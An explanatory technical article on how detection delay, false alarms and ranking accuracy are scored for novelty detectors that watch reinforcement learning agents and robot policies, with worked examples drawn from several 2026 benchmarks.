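# Scoring detection delay, false alarms and accuracy per step and per episode in sequential novelty detection

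## What is scored when a detector watches an agent?

Novelty detection for a trained agent means raising an alarm when the agent's sensors, actuators or surroundings stop behaving as they did during training. Much of the literature calls this anomaly detection or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, note that authors often use the two names interchangeably. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and reward, which does not guarantee how it will behave in conditions it never met. A robot with a smudge on its camera lens will keep acting on the smudged picture. A detector running alongside the agent could stop the machine or hand over to a safe controller, if the alarm comes early enough and false alarms are rare enough that people still heed it.

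Researchers score these detectors with several measures, which give conflicting results. The detector that ranks time steps best in a benchmark can also be the slowest to raise an alarm, because the number a detector computes at each step is different from the alarm that follows from it.

### Episodes, scores and alarms

At time step $t$, the agent is in state $s_t$, takes action $a_t$ and arrives in state $s_{t+1}$. The triple $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is a *transition*. The *policy* is the rule that picks the actions. An *episode* is one run of the task, from the start to its end or to a step limit $T$, and a *trajectory* is the record of an episode. In LunarLander, a simulated landing task, the state consists of eight numbers (position, velocity, tilt, rate of turn and a contact flag for each leg), and the agent has four actions: fire the left, main or right engine, or do nothing.

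A novelty detector turns the trajectory into one number per step, the *anomaly score* $z_t$, which is higher when the evidence of a change is stronger. The score can be a prediction error. For example, a model learns from normal episodes how the lander moves when the main engine fires, and $z_t$ is the squared distance between the predicted next state and the actual one. The score can also be the distance between the current state and the states of normal episodes. An operator sets a *threshold* $h$, and the *alarm* is on at step $t$ whenever $z_t \ge h$.

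Different detectors score on different scales, so a threshold of 3 can't be interpreted on its own. Experimenters usually set the threshold from normal data, for instance at the value that 95% of normal scores fall below.

### The injected-perturbation test

Natural faults are rare and seldom have a known starting time. Experimenters therefore make their own:

1. Run the policy in the unmodified environment and fit the detector on these *clean episodes*.
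2. Set the threshold on clean data as well, ideally on episodes held back from the fitting.
3. Run further episodes in which a perturbation begins at a known step, the *onset* $t^*$, and lasts until the end.
4. Label the steps before $t^*$ clean and all later steps anomalous, $y_t = \mathbf{1}\{t \ge t^*\}$, and compare the scores with the labels.

Failure detection for learned robot policies follows the same pattern, except that the onset is the step at which an annotator judges that the robot began to fail.

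Step 3 can be done in two ways. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark for such detectors, injects sensor faults *post hoc* by editing the recorded observations of a clean episode. The policy acted on clean readings, so the test leaves out whatever a noisy sensor would have made the agent do. Editing the record would not work for a jammed engine, because the recorded states would no longer follow from the actions. The benchmark therefore injects actuator and dynamics faults *online*, in the simulator while the policy is flying.

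The labels depend only on whether a step comes after the perturbation's onset, regardless of how much has changed. One perturbation in OOD-RL-Bench distorts the lander's motion only at steps where the policy commands the main engine, yet every step after onset is labelled "anomalous". Another ramps up over 200 steps. At its full setting, it multiplies each change of state by only 1.15 at 20 steps after onset and by 2.5 at the end of the ramp. A low score is reasonable for a step with little or no distortion, but it still counts as a miss under these labels.

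The position of the onset also affects the share of steps that are anomalous. Nasvytis and colleagues choose it at random, leaving a margin of five steps at either end of the episode, so that clean and anomalous steps balance on average. OOD-RL-Bench fixes it a third of the way through, which makes 334 of the 500 steps anomalous.

### True positives, false positives and AUROC

At a given threshold, an anomalous step with the alarm on is a true positive and a clean step with the alarm on is a false positive. Two rates follow:

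$$\text{TPR}(h) = \Pr(z_t \ge h \mid y_t = 1), \qquad \text{FPR}(h) = \Pr(z_t \ge h \mid y_t = 0).$$

Lowering $h$ raises both, or at least lowers neither. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, from (0, 0) where no step raises an alarm to (1, 1) where all do. AUROC is the area under that curve. As Sameni (2025), in *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves*, derives, this area equals a ranking probability. With half credit for ties, which finite data often contain,

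$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(z^+ > z^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(z^+ = z^-),$$

where $z^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen anomalous item and $z^-$ that of a randomly chosen clean one. Random scores earn 0.5 and perfect separation earns 1.

Take a ten-step episode with its onset at step 6:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
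| Score | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Four anomalous steps and six clean ones make 24 pairs. Step 6, at 0.3, scores higher than three clean steps and ties with one, which counts as 3.5. Step 7 scores higher than five clean steps and lower than step 3. Steps 8 and 9 score higher than all six. The total is 3.5 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 20.5, so the AUROC is 20.5/24, or about 0.854.

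A related measure, FPR at 95% TPR, uses a single point on the ROC curve. It is the share of clean items that set off the alarm at the highest threshold that still catches 95% of the anomalous items. With only four anomalous steps, 95% means all four, so the threshold must drop to 0.3. Three of the six clean steps reach that value, so the result is 0.5. Lower is better, and a detector with no information scores about 0.95. The threshold is set from the anomalous scores, which no operator has in advance, so the measure describes how far the lowest anomalous scores fall within the range of the clean ones and does not give the false alarm rate of a deployed detector.

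### Precision and the share of anomalous steps

*Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall* is another name for the true positive rate. Plotting one against the other over all thresholds gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it is AUPRC. If $\pi$ is the share of anomalous items in the test data, then

$$\text{precision}(h) = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}(h)}{\pi\,\text{TPR}(h) + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}(h)}.$$

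The two rates, and therefore the ROC curve, do not depend on $\pi$, but precision does. In the ten-step episode, AUPRC, estimated as usual by average precision, is 0.83. If each clean step is copied ten times, as if the same behaviour had gone on for longer before the fault, average precision falls to 0.59, although the detector is the same. AUROC stays at 0.854 and FPR at 95% TPR stays at 0.5.

The chance level also depends on which steps are scored. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on finding cuts in films, shows in a simulation that random scores get an average precision equal to the share of positives. With the original labels of OOD-RL-Bench, that share is 334/500 = 0.668, so an AUPRC of 0.70 would be barely above chance. If every anomalous step is paired with a clean one, chance falls to 0.5, and 0.70 would be a meaningful improvement over it.

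Researchers disagree about whether AUPRC is the better measure for rare events. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend it for data with far more negatives than positives, where readers tend to misjudge what a low false positive rate means. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) rejects the common claim that AUPRC gives more weight to the rare class, because both areas are weighted averages over the false positive rate and AUPRC gives more weight to thresholds that flag few items. The 2015 argument hardly applies to injected perturbations, where anomalous steps are often the majority and their share depends on where the experimenter put the onset, not on how often faults occur in service.

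### Why trajectories are harder to score than images

All these measures come from settings with separate items, such as photographs in a folder. Sameni notes that the counted rates converge on the true ones when the samples are independent. The steps of an episode are not independent. The lander at step 301 is almost where it was at step 300, and a detector that averages over recent steps makes neighbouring scores even more alike. A 500-step episode therefore carries much less information than 500 photographs, and an error bar that treats each step as a separate trial will usually be too narrow. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (ACTI for short), count each trained policy as one observation, because all the episodes of a policy share its behaviour and the detectors fitted to it.

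Scores can also drift upwards over an episode that has no fault, so both 2026 studies compare each score after onset with the score at the same step of a *clean twin*, an unperturbed episode with the same random seed.

An agent's actions also affect what it observes next, whereas a classifier's output on one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. Once an engine sticks, the lander reaches positions it would not otherwise have reached, the policy responds to them, and the states become unusual whatever the original cause. A high score late in such an episode may therefore reflect the consequences of the fault and reveal little about the fault itself. OOD-RL-Bench gives its detectors the commanded actions but not the executed ones, so no detector can compare the two directly. The feedback from actions to observations can also make the last hundred steps much easier to flag than the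 first ten. AUROC over steps weights every step equally, so the last hundred count ten times as much as the first ten, even though an operator who wants to prevent a crash cares mostly about the first ten.

### Separate questions, separate measures

AUROC, AUPRC and FPR at 95% TPR all concern one question: does the score rank anomalous steps above clean ones? An operator also wants to know whether an alarm comes at all, how soon after the onset it comes, and how often the alarm is wrong. The answers depend on the threshold, which AUROC leaves out. The ten-step episode gives different answers at three thresholds:

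| Threshold | First alarm at or after onset | Delay | Clean steps with the alarm on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | step 7 | 1 step | 1 of 6 | 0.854 |
| 0.7 | step 8 | 2 steps | 0 of 6 | 0.854 |
| 0.95 | none | no detection | 0 of 6 | 0.854 |

Nasvytis and colleagues also criticize earlier work for relying mainly on AUROC over single transitions, which gives no rule for deciding that something has gone wrong. They report detection time as well as AUROC.

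### Two benchmarks from 2026

OOD-RL-Bench tests eight detectors on one policy, a deep Q-network that has learned to land reliably in LunarLander, with episodes limited to 500 steps. It fits the detectors on 30 clean episodes, then runs 20 episodes for each of nine perturbations. The perturbation always starts at step 166.

Five of the perturbations are post hoc:

- *Gaussian state noise* adds random error to every reading.
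- *State feature dropout* sets readings to zero at random.
- *Correlation break* shuffles the values of some readings across time.
- *Regime switch* shifts all readings and widens their spread.
- *Observation delay* substitutes the state from up to ten steps earlier.

The other four act online:

- *Stuck actuator* repeats an earlier action in place of the commanded one.
- *Dynamics scaling* enlarges every change of state by a constant factor.
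- *Action-conditioned dynamics* does so only when the policy commands the main engine.
- *Gradual drift* brings the enlargement in over 200 steps.

Mittag and colleagues present the resulting figures as a worked example of the framework. The figures cover only one policy in one environment, so they can hardly be more than that.

ACTI, a much larger study by the same three authors, adds five environments to LunarLander: Acrobot, a two-link pendulum; the simulated walkers HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid; and a miniature version of the video game Breakout with pixel observations. Episodes last 500 steps in LunarLander and Acrobot and 1,000 in the others. The onset is again one third of the way through, although the paper's example for a 500-step episode puts it at step 167, one step later than in OOD-RL-Bench. Each environment has ten separately trained policies, and each policy provides 30 clean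 episodes for fitting, 20 for recording how scores normally behave at each time step, 20 for setting thresholds and 20 for testing.

They also fixed the severity of every perturbation before running any detector, so that nobody could choose levels that favoured a particular one. Of the 54 pairs of environment and perturbation, 39 passed this screening. The headline averages use only the four perturbations that passed in every environment: Gaussian noise, feature dropout, regime switch and stuck actuator, each at five levels of severity. These averages exclude observation delay and action-conditioned dynamics, the two hardest cases in OOD-RL-Bench, so the two studies' averages are not comparable.

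The ACTI study compares fifteen detectors. Eleven are baselines, and the other four are ACTI, STI, occupancy-only and ACTI+O. ACTI-Forward is a control and is not counted among the fifteen.

| Detector | What the anomaly score measures | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the clean mean, scaled by the clean covariance | Both 2026 studies |
| KDE density | How improbable the state is under a density estimated from clean states | Both 2026 studies |
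| Autoencoder | Error of a network trained to reproduce clean inputs | Both 2026 studies |
| Ensemble disagreement | Spread among several models' predictions of the next state | Both 2026 studies |
| Forward reconstruction error | Prediction error of a single next-state model | ACTI study |
| PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model) | Smallest prediction error among next states sampled from an ensemble | All three |
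| PEDM+C | Running sum of PEDM's excess scores | Nasvytis and colleagues |
| Time-series features | Distance of rolling-window statistics from their clean values | Both 2026 studies |
| CUSUM (cumulative sum) | Running sum of deviations from a clean reference | Both 2026 studies |
| Lyapunov divergence | Speed at which nearby stretches of trajectory move apart | Both 2026 studies |
| DEXTER | How easily random splits isolate the time-series features of a recent window | ACTI study; Nasvytis and colleagues |
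| DEXTER+C | Running sum of DEXTER's excess scores | ACTI study; Nasvytis and colleagues |
| ACTI | Departure from normal of the gap between a forward and a reverse transition model, averaged over 20 steps | ACTI study |
| STI | As ACTI, without the actions | ACTI study |
| ACTI-Forward | As ACTI, with the forward model alone | ACTI study (control) |
| Occupancy-only | Distance of the state–action pair from clean pairs | ACTI study |
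| ACTI+O | Equal mix of ACTI and occupancy-only | ACTI study |

The two studies also set their alarm thresholds differently. In OOD-RL-Bench, the threshold for most detectors is a high percentile of their clean scores, but PEDM's is the highest score it gave to any held-out clean transition. In the ACTI study, Mittag and colleagues used the 95th percentile of clean scores for PEDM and every other detector except DEXTER+C, whose threshold comes from the peak of its running sum in each clean episode. PEDM computes its score the same way in both studies, but the score must be much higher to trigger an alarm in OOD-RL-Bench.

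## How is the delay between onset and alarm measured?

Once an operator has fixed the threshold $h$, *detection delay* is the number of steps from onset to the first alarm at or after it:

$$D = \min\{t \ge t^* : z_t \ge h\} - t^*.$$

The formula leaves open how to score cases where no alarm comes or where the alarm comes before the change. Researchers handle these cases differently, so their average delays for the same set of alarms can differ by a factor of thirty.

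### Four episodes and five averages

In a 500-step episode with the onset at step 166, as in OOD-RL-Bench, an alarm at the onset step has a delay of 0, and an alarm at the last step, 499, has a delay of 333. Because 333 is the longest possible delay, 334 can represent a miss.

| Episode | Alarms | Delay | Distance from first alarm to onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First alarm at step 168 | 2 | 2 |
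| B | First alarm at step 170 | 4 | 4 |
| C | None | 334 (miss) | 334 (miss) |
| D | On at step 146, then off, on again at step 166 | 0 | 20 |

One convention averages the delay over correct detections only. This excludes episode C, which has no alarm, and episode D, whose first alarm was false. The delays in episodes A and B are 2 and 4 steps, so the mean is 3. This mean can improve when the detector misses hard episodes. If a higher threshold turned B into a miss and did not change A's delay, the mean would fall from 3 to 2.

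Mittag and colleagues take the first alarm at or after onset, ignore any earlier ones, and record a miss as the 334 steps that were left. Statisticians call such a value *censored* because the true delay is at least that long, but observation ended before it could be measured. For delays of 0, 2 and 4 and one miss recorded as 334, the mean is 85 and the median is 3.

Ignoring the early alarm makes sense only if another measure penalizes it, as the false alarm rate does. An operator who stops the machine at the first alarm would have stopped episode D at step 146 and never seen the alarm at step 166. The benchmark can give D a delay of 0 because its detectors score a recording, which continues after an alarm.

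*Mean absolute timing error* penalizes early alarms as well as late ones. It averages the distance between the first alarm and the onset in either direction, which gives (2 + 4 + 334 + 20)/4 = 90. An alarm 20 steps early is penalized as much as one 20 steps late, although a false stop and a late stop rarely do an operator equal harm. Keeping the sign would be worse, because early and late errors would cancel. Episode D would contribute −20, the mean would fall to 80, and a detector that was 100 steps early half the time and 100 steps late the other half would average zero.

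In the last convention, the delay is the number of steps from the start of the episode to the alarm, divided by the episode's length, and it is usually averaged over flagged episodes only. The alarms at steps 168, 170 and 146 give an average of 0.32. Without the false alarm in D, the average would be 0.34, so the false alarm improves the score.

Two useless detectors, one with its alarm always on and one with its alarm never on, show how easy each measure is to fool:

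| Measure | Four episodes | Always on | Never on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean delay, correct detections only | 3 | undefined | undefined |
| Mean delay, misses recorded as 334 | 85 | 0 | 334 |
| Median delay, misses recorded as 334 | 3 | 0 | 334 |
| Mean absolute timing error, misses recorded as 334 | 90 | 166 | 334 |
| Time from start divided by length, flagged episodes only | 0.32 | 0 | undefined |

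Three of the five measures give the always-on detector a perfect score. Absolute timing error penalizes it, but the penalty depends on where the experimenter put the onset. With the onset at step 400, the always-on detector would score 400 and the silent one 100, which reverses their ranking.

### Why a censored mean is hard to read

Let $m$ be the miss rate, $H$ the number of steps from onset to the end, and $\bar D_{\text{det}}$ the mean delay in the episodes with an alarm at or after onset. When every episode has the same $H$, the censored mean is

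$$\bar D = mH + (1-m)\,\bar D_{\text{det}}.$$

In the example this is 0.25 × 334 + 0.75 × 2 = 83.5 + 1.5 = 85, so the single miss accounts for 83.5 of the 85 steps. A detector that alarmed 85 steps after onset in every episode would get the same score, though it would never miss and would be too slow to prevent a crash within the first 50 steps.

The mean also grows with the length of the recording, even when the detector behaves the same way. In a 1,000-step episode with the onset at step 333, a miss counts as 667 steps, and the same four outcomes would average about 168.

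Published averages have the same ambiguity. In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM's mean delay on dynamics scaling is 297.3 steps over 20 episodes. All 20 alarms could have come about 297 steps after onset, or 17 episodes could equally have had no alarm, each counted as 334 steps, while the other three had one after about 89 steps. These are different problems for a designer, because the first detector is slow and the second usually misses the change. Mittag and colleagues attribute PEDM's long delays to its conservative threshold, which would explain either pattern. Only an average at the ceiling is easy to interpret, such as PEDM's 334.0 on action-conditioned dynamics, which is the value for a detector that never alarms.

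The median is much less sensitive to misses than the mean, as long as fewer than half of the episodes are missed, but it can also hide them. If episode C had produced an alarm after 5 steps, the median of 0, 2, 4 and 5 would still be 3. The miss rate needs to be reported with the median, because "median 3 steps, 25% missed" is much more useful to an operator than "mean 85".

### Survival curves

A *survival curve* keeps all of this information. It plots the share of episodes that still have no alarm $d$ steps after onset:

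$$S(d) = \Pr(D > d).$$

For the four episodes the curve starts at 0.75, because D has an alarm at the onset step. It drops to 0.5 at $d = 2$ and to 0.25 at $d = 4$, and it stays there until the recording ends. The final height is the miss rate. The curve also answers the question an operator is likely to ask, such as how many faults the detector catches within ten steps (here 75%). The area under it is the censored mean:

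$$\sum_{d=0}^{333} S(d) = 0.75 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 330 = 85.$$

The long flat tail contributes 82.5 of those 85 steps, which makes the effect of the miss visible at once.

If the onset varies, some episodes leave hundreds of steps for an alarm and others only a handful. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical statisticians use when patients leave a trial early, allows for this:

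$$\hat S(d) = \prod_{k \le d}\left(1 - \frac{a_k}{n_k}\right).$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of episodes still running without an alarm $k$ steps after onset, and $a_k$ is the number of those that get their first alarm at that step. An episode with ten steps left counts towards only the first ten steps of the curve. Few episodes may remain near the right-hand end, so the plot should show how many.

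The estimator assumes that the time an episode ends is independent of how soon the alarm would have come. This holds when an episode ends at a time limit, but not when it ends in a crash caused by the fault. In that case the detector has failed at its task, and dropping the episode would overstate its performance. The episode should continue to count as a miss at every later step.

### Random onsets and the DEXTER results

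Nasvytis and colleagues report *detection time*, the average number of steps before the detector classifies an anomalous episode as out-of-distribution. They don't state whether they count from the onset or from the start of the episode, but their results strongly suggest that either they count from the onset or the runs used to measure detection time contained the anomaly from the first step. Their new test scenarios have random onsets and episodes of about 200 steps, so a correct alarm would come around step 100 or later on average if they counted from the start of the episode. Yet DEXTER+C averages 8.0 steps in one Acrobot scenario. Frequent false alarms could also produce such a low figure, but DEXTER+C's threshold is meant to flag only 1% of clean episodes. The 8.0 is also shorter than DEXTER's ten-step window, which fits better with a window that was already full when the anomaly began.

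They record a miss as a delay equal to the maximum episode length, about 200. If delay is measured from a random onset, this is longer than the censored delay, which would be the number of steps left in the episode. With the onset at step 190, for example, the slowest possible alarm has a delay of 9, but a miss counts as 200. A detector that never alarms therefore scores 200, whereas censoring at the end of the episode would give it an average of about 100.

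If a miss is instead recorded as the number of steps left in the episode, a miss with the onset at step 190 would count as a delay of only ten steps and look like a fairly quick detection. Neither rule distinguishes a detector that failed from one that had no time to succeed. The Kaplan–Meier curve does, because it uses the ten steps without an alarm and treats what would have happened later as unknown.

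Episodes that end early raise the same difficulty. On Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, DEXTER+C has a detection time of 48.2 under a minor external force and 200.0 under a severe one. Nasvytis and colleagues attribute DEXTER's weakness on severe anomalies to its need for a longer window of data. The pole may fall before enough of the window contains the disturbance. A run that lasted only a few steps would then count as 200 in the average.

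### Average delay error

Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, measure delay from the earliest step at which the change is observable. Their *average delay error* is the gap between that step and the detection, averaged over all episodes with a novelty. They describe it as how many steps "off" the detector is, which suggests an absolute distance, but they give no rule for early alarms or misses. Even with the miss recorded as 334, the average for the four episodes above could be 80, 85 or 90, depending on how early alarms are counted. They measure false positives separately, in the unmodified environments.

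The tests use a *world model*, a network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. The proposed detector, the KL bound, compares the model's internal predictions with and without the current image and with and without the agent's history. It raises an alarm when an inequality that normally holds between them fails, so nobody has to tune a threshold. One rival, PP-Mare, compares the image that the model predicted with its reconstruction after seeing the real one. The other, RIQN (Recurrent Implicit Quantile Network), applies CUSUM to the prediction errors of an ensemble. Both rivals need tuning. A selection of the average delay errors, in steps:

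| Change | Clock starts | KL bound | PP-Mare | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cars become invisible | Step 100 | ≤ 0.01 | 2.33 | 2.87 |
| Boxing: one arm stops working | First attempt to use it | 52.6 | 22.5 | 347.5 |
| SeaQuest: gravity grows stronger | Step 300 | 45.8 | 24.1 | 157.3 |
| Cartpole: stronger joint damping | Step 30 | 25.0 | 94.5 | 1.66 |
| Quadruped: slightly longer shins | Step 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 13.3 |

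In seven of the twelve Atari tests, the KL bound's average error is at most 0.01 steps. Over the 300 episodes that Zollicoffer and colleagues describe, that is at most three steps of error in total. A single miss recorded at any realistic horizon would exceed this total, so the result is convincing unless the average excludes misses. RIQN's 347.5 steps in Boxing are much harder to interpret, because they could come from late alarms or from misses, and no miss rate is reported with them.

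RIQN has the shortest delay in that row, 1.66 steps on Cartpole, but its other Cartpole results suggest that many of the quick alarms had little to do with the damping. Its AUROC is 0.520, barely above chance, and its false positive rate reaches 68% in the unmodified environment. The AUROC alone would not be enough to show this, because CUSUM accumulates evidence across many scores. Zollicoffer and colleagues attribute RIQN's short delays in the simulated-robot tests to its higher false positive rates.

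Starting the clock at step 1 also leaves almost no novelty-free period in which an early alarm could show up. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that the anomaly scores of the KL bound and PP-Mare tend to be higher in the first few steps of any episode, before the world model has a history to work from. Some of the very short delays on the Quadruped may reflect this start-up effect. A false positive rate below 1% doesn't rule it out, since five false alarms at the start of a 500-step episode are only 1% of its steps.

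### When the onset itself is uncertain

A fault can exist for some time before it has any effect. In one of the MiniGrid tests, where an agent moves through a small grid of rooms, a door no longer opens even with the key. The delay is measured from the agent's first attempt to open it, because every observation before then is normal and no detector could do better than guess. The action-conditioned fault in OOD-RL-Bench also has no effect until the main engine fires, but the delay there is measured from step 166 whether or not the engine is firing. If the policy first fires it at step 181, every detector's delay includes 15 steps in which there was nothing to detect.

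Measuring the delay from the first observable effect is fairer to the detector, but it makes the onset depend on the policy and on what the experimenter considers observable. It also doesn't show how long the fault went unnoticed in total. A study can report both the time from the fault to its first effect and the time from that effect to the alarm.

Gradual changes have no natural starting point. For the benchmark's 200-step gradual drift, delay is counted from the first, barely perceptible distortion. The time-series detector's average delay is 81.3 steps on this drift and 26.9 on the abrupt version of the same fault, counting misses as 334 steps in both. Part of the difference is the time the change took to grow. If an experimenter moved the onset 100 steps later, to the midpoint of the ramp, because smaller distortions are harmless, an alarm 81 steps into the ramp would be 19 steps early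 and would count as false under some scoring rules. Reporting the size of the distortion at the alarm avoids having to choose an onset.

An alarm after onset may also be caused by something other than the novelty. Zollicoffer and colleagues disabled the goal in a MiniGrid task and counted only contact with the disabled goal as novel. The KL bound's accuracy was 0.49, apparently because it also flagged the view from the far side of an open door, which the agent had rarely seen in training. Training the agent from both sides of the room raised accuracy to 0.91. If delay had been measured from the moment the goal was disabled, the alarm at the door would have counted as a detection.

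With robot failures, the measured delay also depends on human judgement about when the failure began. For example, a robot arm might reach for a bowl and close its gripper beside the rim. One annotator dates the failure to step 200, when the hand leaves the right path, and another to step 230, when the fingers close on nothing. These labels are two seconds apart at 15 steps per second. An alarm at step 215 is 15 steps late by the first label and 15 steps early by the second. Computing the delay from both the earliest and the latest label gives a range. If two detectors' delays differ by less than the width of this range, the difference is weak evidence that one is faster.

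### Normalised detection time

Counting from the start of the run avoids the need for an onset. Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, do this for robot arms whose policies follow spoken-style instructions such as "put the bowl on the plate". They label each run only as a success or a failure. For a failed run $n$ that the detector flags at step $t_n$, the *normalised detection time* is

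$$\text{DT}_n = \frac{t_n}{T_{\max} - 1},$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the length of the longest run of that task. They average it over the correctly flagged failures and set it to 1 if there are none.

The division makes long and short tasks comparable, but it treats runs of different lengths unequally. If the longest run has 500 steps, a failed run that stops after 160 can't score worse than 159/499, or 0.32, even if the alarm comes on its last step. The measure is also coarse, because the detector computes a score only when the policy plans its next batch of actions, which on the real robot happens every 15 steps, or once a second.

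A more important problem is that normalised detection time doesn't distinguish a detector that predicted a failure from one that raised the alarm without any evidence. In the real-robot tests, unfamiliar objects are on the table from the first frame, yet 85 of the 152 runs succeed. An alarm at step 0 is therefore correct in all 152 runs as a report of novelty, but in only 67 as a prediction of failure. Normalised detection time gives the alarm a good score in those 67 runs and leaves out the other 85.

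Römer and colleagues warn that a detector can get a low detection time by alarming instantly on every run, or by alarming on very few. They therefore rank detection times only among methods that flag at least 40% of failed runs and leave at least 40% of successful runs unflagged. This rule excludes RND-OE, a detector of unfamiliar observations, from the real-robot ranking because it left only 39.8% of successful runs unflagged. The rule is still lenient, because a detector that alarmed at step 0 on every failed run and on 59% of successful runs would qualify and rank first with a detection time of 0.

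## How are false alarms counted?

A detection delay means little without the number of false alarms. Researchers count the time steps with a false alarm, the episodes with one, the separate false alarms, or the steps until the first one. Detectors that score the same on one of these measures can differ greatly on another.

Suppose two detectors each watch ten clean episodes of 500 steps. Detector A raises one alarm, which starts at step 200 of one episode and lasts 250 steps. Detector B raises a one-step alarm every 20 steps (at steps 19, 39, 59 and so on) in all ten episodes, which also adds up to 250 steps.

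| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step false alarm rate | 5% | 5% |
| Per-episode false alarm rate | 10% | 100% |
| Separate alarms | 1 | 250 |
| Average run length to false alarm | about 4,700 steps | 19 steps |

Nine of A's ten episodes end without a false alarm, so its average run length can only be estimated. The estimate is the 4,700 steps before any alarm (200 + 9 × 500) divided by the number of first alarms, which is one. It assumes that a false alarm is equally likely at every step.

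The right unit depends on what happens when the alarm goes off. If a safe controller takes over while the alarm is on, both detectors interrupt 5% of normal operation. If the first alarm stops the machine, A stops one episode in ten and B stops every episode. If a technician has to investigate every alarm, the number of separate alarms matters, and that number depends on the rule for merging them. For example, if alarms with fewer than 20 quiet steps between them count as one, B's 250 alarms become ten. Average run length suits a machine that runs continuously, because a per-episode rate rises with the length of the episode.

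### From a per-step rate to a per-episode rate

If each of $n$ clean steps has the same chance $p$ of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one is

$$P_{\text{episode}} = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

OOD-RL-Bench has 166 steps before the fault begins. With $p$ = 5%, the formula gives $1 - 0.95^{166}$ = 99.98%, so almost every episode would contain a false alarm in those steps. A threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, which the ACTI study uses for nearly all its detectors, gives this 5% false alarm rate per step. To keep the per-episode rate at 5%, the per-step rate would have to be $1 - 0.95^{1/166}$, or about 0.03%, which is one step in roughly 3,200. At that per-step rate, 14% of clean 500-step episodes would still contain a false alarm.

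These figures depend on independence, which trajectories don't have. The expected number of alarm steps is $np$, here 8.3, however the scores are correlated, because expectations add up regardless. That number is also a product:

$$np = P_{\text{episode}} \times (\text{mean number of alarm steps in episodes that have any}).$$

When alarms cluster, the second factor grows and the first must shrink. A simple model shows by how much. Let the score keep its value for a block of steps and then jump to a fresh one:

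| How long a score lasts | Expected alarm steps | Episodes with a false alarm | Alarm steps in each of those |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (independent) | 8.3 | 99.98% | 8.3 |
| 20 steps | 8.3 | 37% | 22.4 |
| All 166 steps | 8.3 | 5% | 166 |

Detectors whose scores cover several recent steps, such as DEXTER and ACTI, add to the clustering. A designer who used the independence formula to choose a per-step rate of 0.03% would therefore often set the threshold higher than necessary and miss faults as a result. A 5% per-step rate is consistent with any per-episode rate from 5% to 100%, and only counting the episodes with false alarms can narrow that range.

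### Alarms before onset and alarms in clean episodes

Experimenters can count false alarms in clean episodes or in the part of a perturbed episode before the onset. The two rates should agree, apart from chance, if the onset doesn't depend on what happens in the episode, if clean and perturbed episodes don't differ before it, and if both counts cover the same time steps. Comparing 166 steps before onset with 500-step clean episodes would make the clean episodes look worse because they are longer. When each perturbed episode has a clean twin, the two are identical up to the onset, so counting both adds no information. A difference in that case points to a mistake, such as a smoothing filter that averages over later steps and so lets the fault affect scores from before the onset.

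Robot failures seldom meet these conditions. A run that fails at step 200 may have started from an awkward position, so its first 199 steps may not represent normal behaviour. An alarm during those steps could be a useful warning or a coincidence. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) counts an alarm at any time in a failed run as a correct detection and takes the earliest alarm as the detection time. Under this rule, an alarm in the first second counts as a very early detection, even if it is a coincidence. A researcher can check for this by counting alarms over the same steps of successful runs. If alarms are just as common there, the early alarms don't help predict failure.

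### Setting a threshold for whole episodes

A designer can avoid the conversion from steps to episodes by calibrating on episodes directly:

1. Run the policy in $N$ clean episodes that played no part in training the detector.
2. Record the highest anomaly score in each episode.
3. Sort these maxima from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \le \dots \le s_{(N)}$.
4. Choose a tolerable per-episode false alarm rate $\alpha$ and set the threshold to $h = s_{(k)}$, where $k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$.
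5. Raise the alarm whenever a score is strictly above $h$.

An episode has a false alarm exactly when its maximum is above $h$, so correlation between steps no longer matters. Statisticians call this procedure *split conformal prediction*, and it comes with a guarantee for a new clean episode:

$$\Pr\left(\max_t z_t > h\right) \le \alpha.$$

The guarantee requires the calibration episodes and the new one to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* that taking one maximum per trajectory means only whole trajectories have to be exchangeable, so it doesn't matter that the steps within them are not.

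If the episodes are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new episode's maximum is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ ranks. With 19 calibration episodes and a 5% target, $k = \lceil 20 \times 0.95 \rceil = 19$, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 maxima. A false alarm occurs only if the new episode has the highest maximum of all 20, and the chance of that is 1 in 20.

A threshold set at an observed episode maximum needs at least 19 episodes to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, and at least 99 to guarantee 1%. With ten episodes, even the largest maximum guarantees only 1/11, or 9.1%. Agia calibrates on ten successful runs of a chair-pushing robot at the 95th percentile, which is too few for a 5% guarantee.

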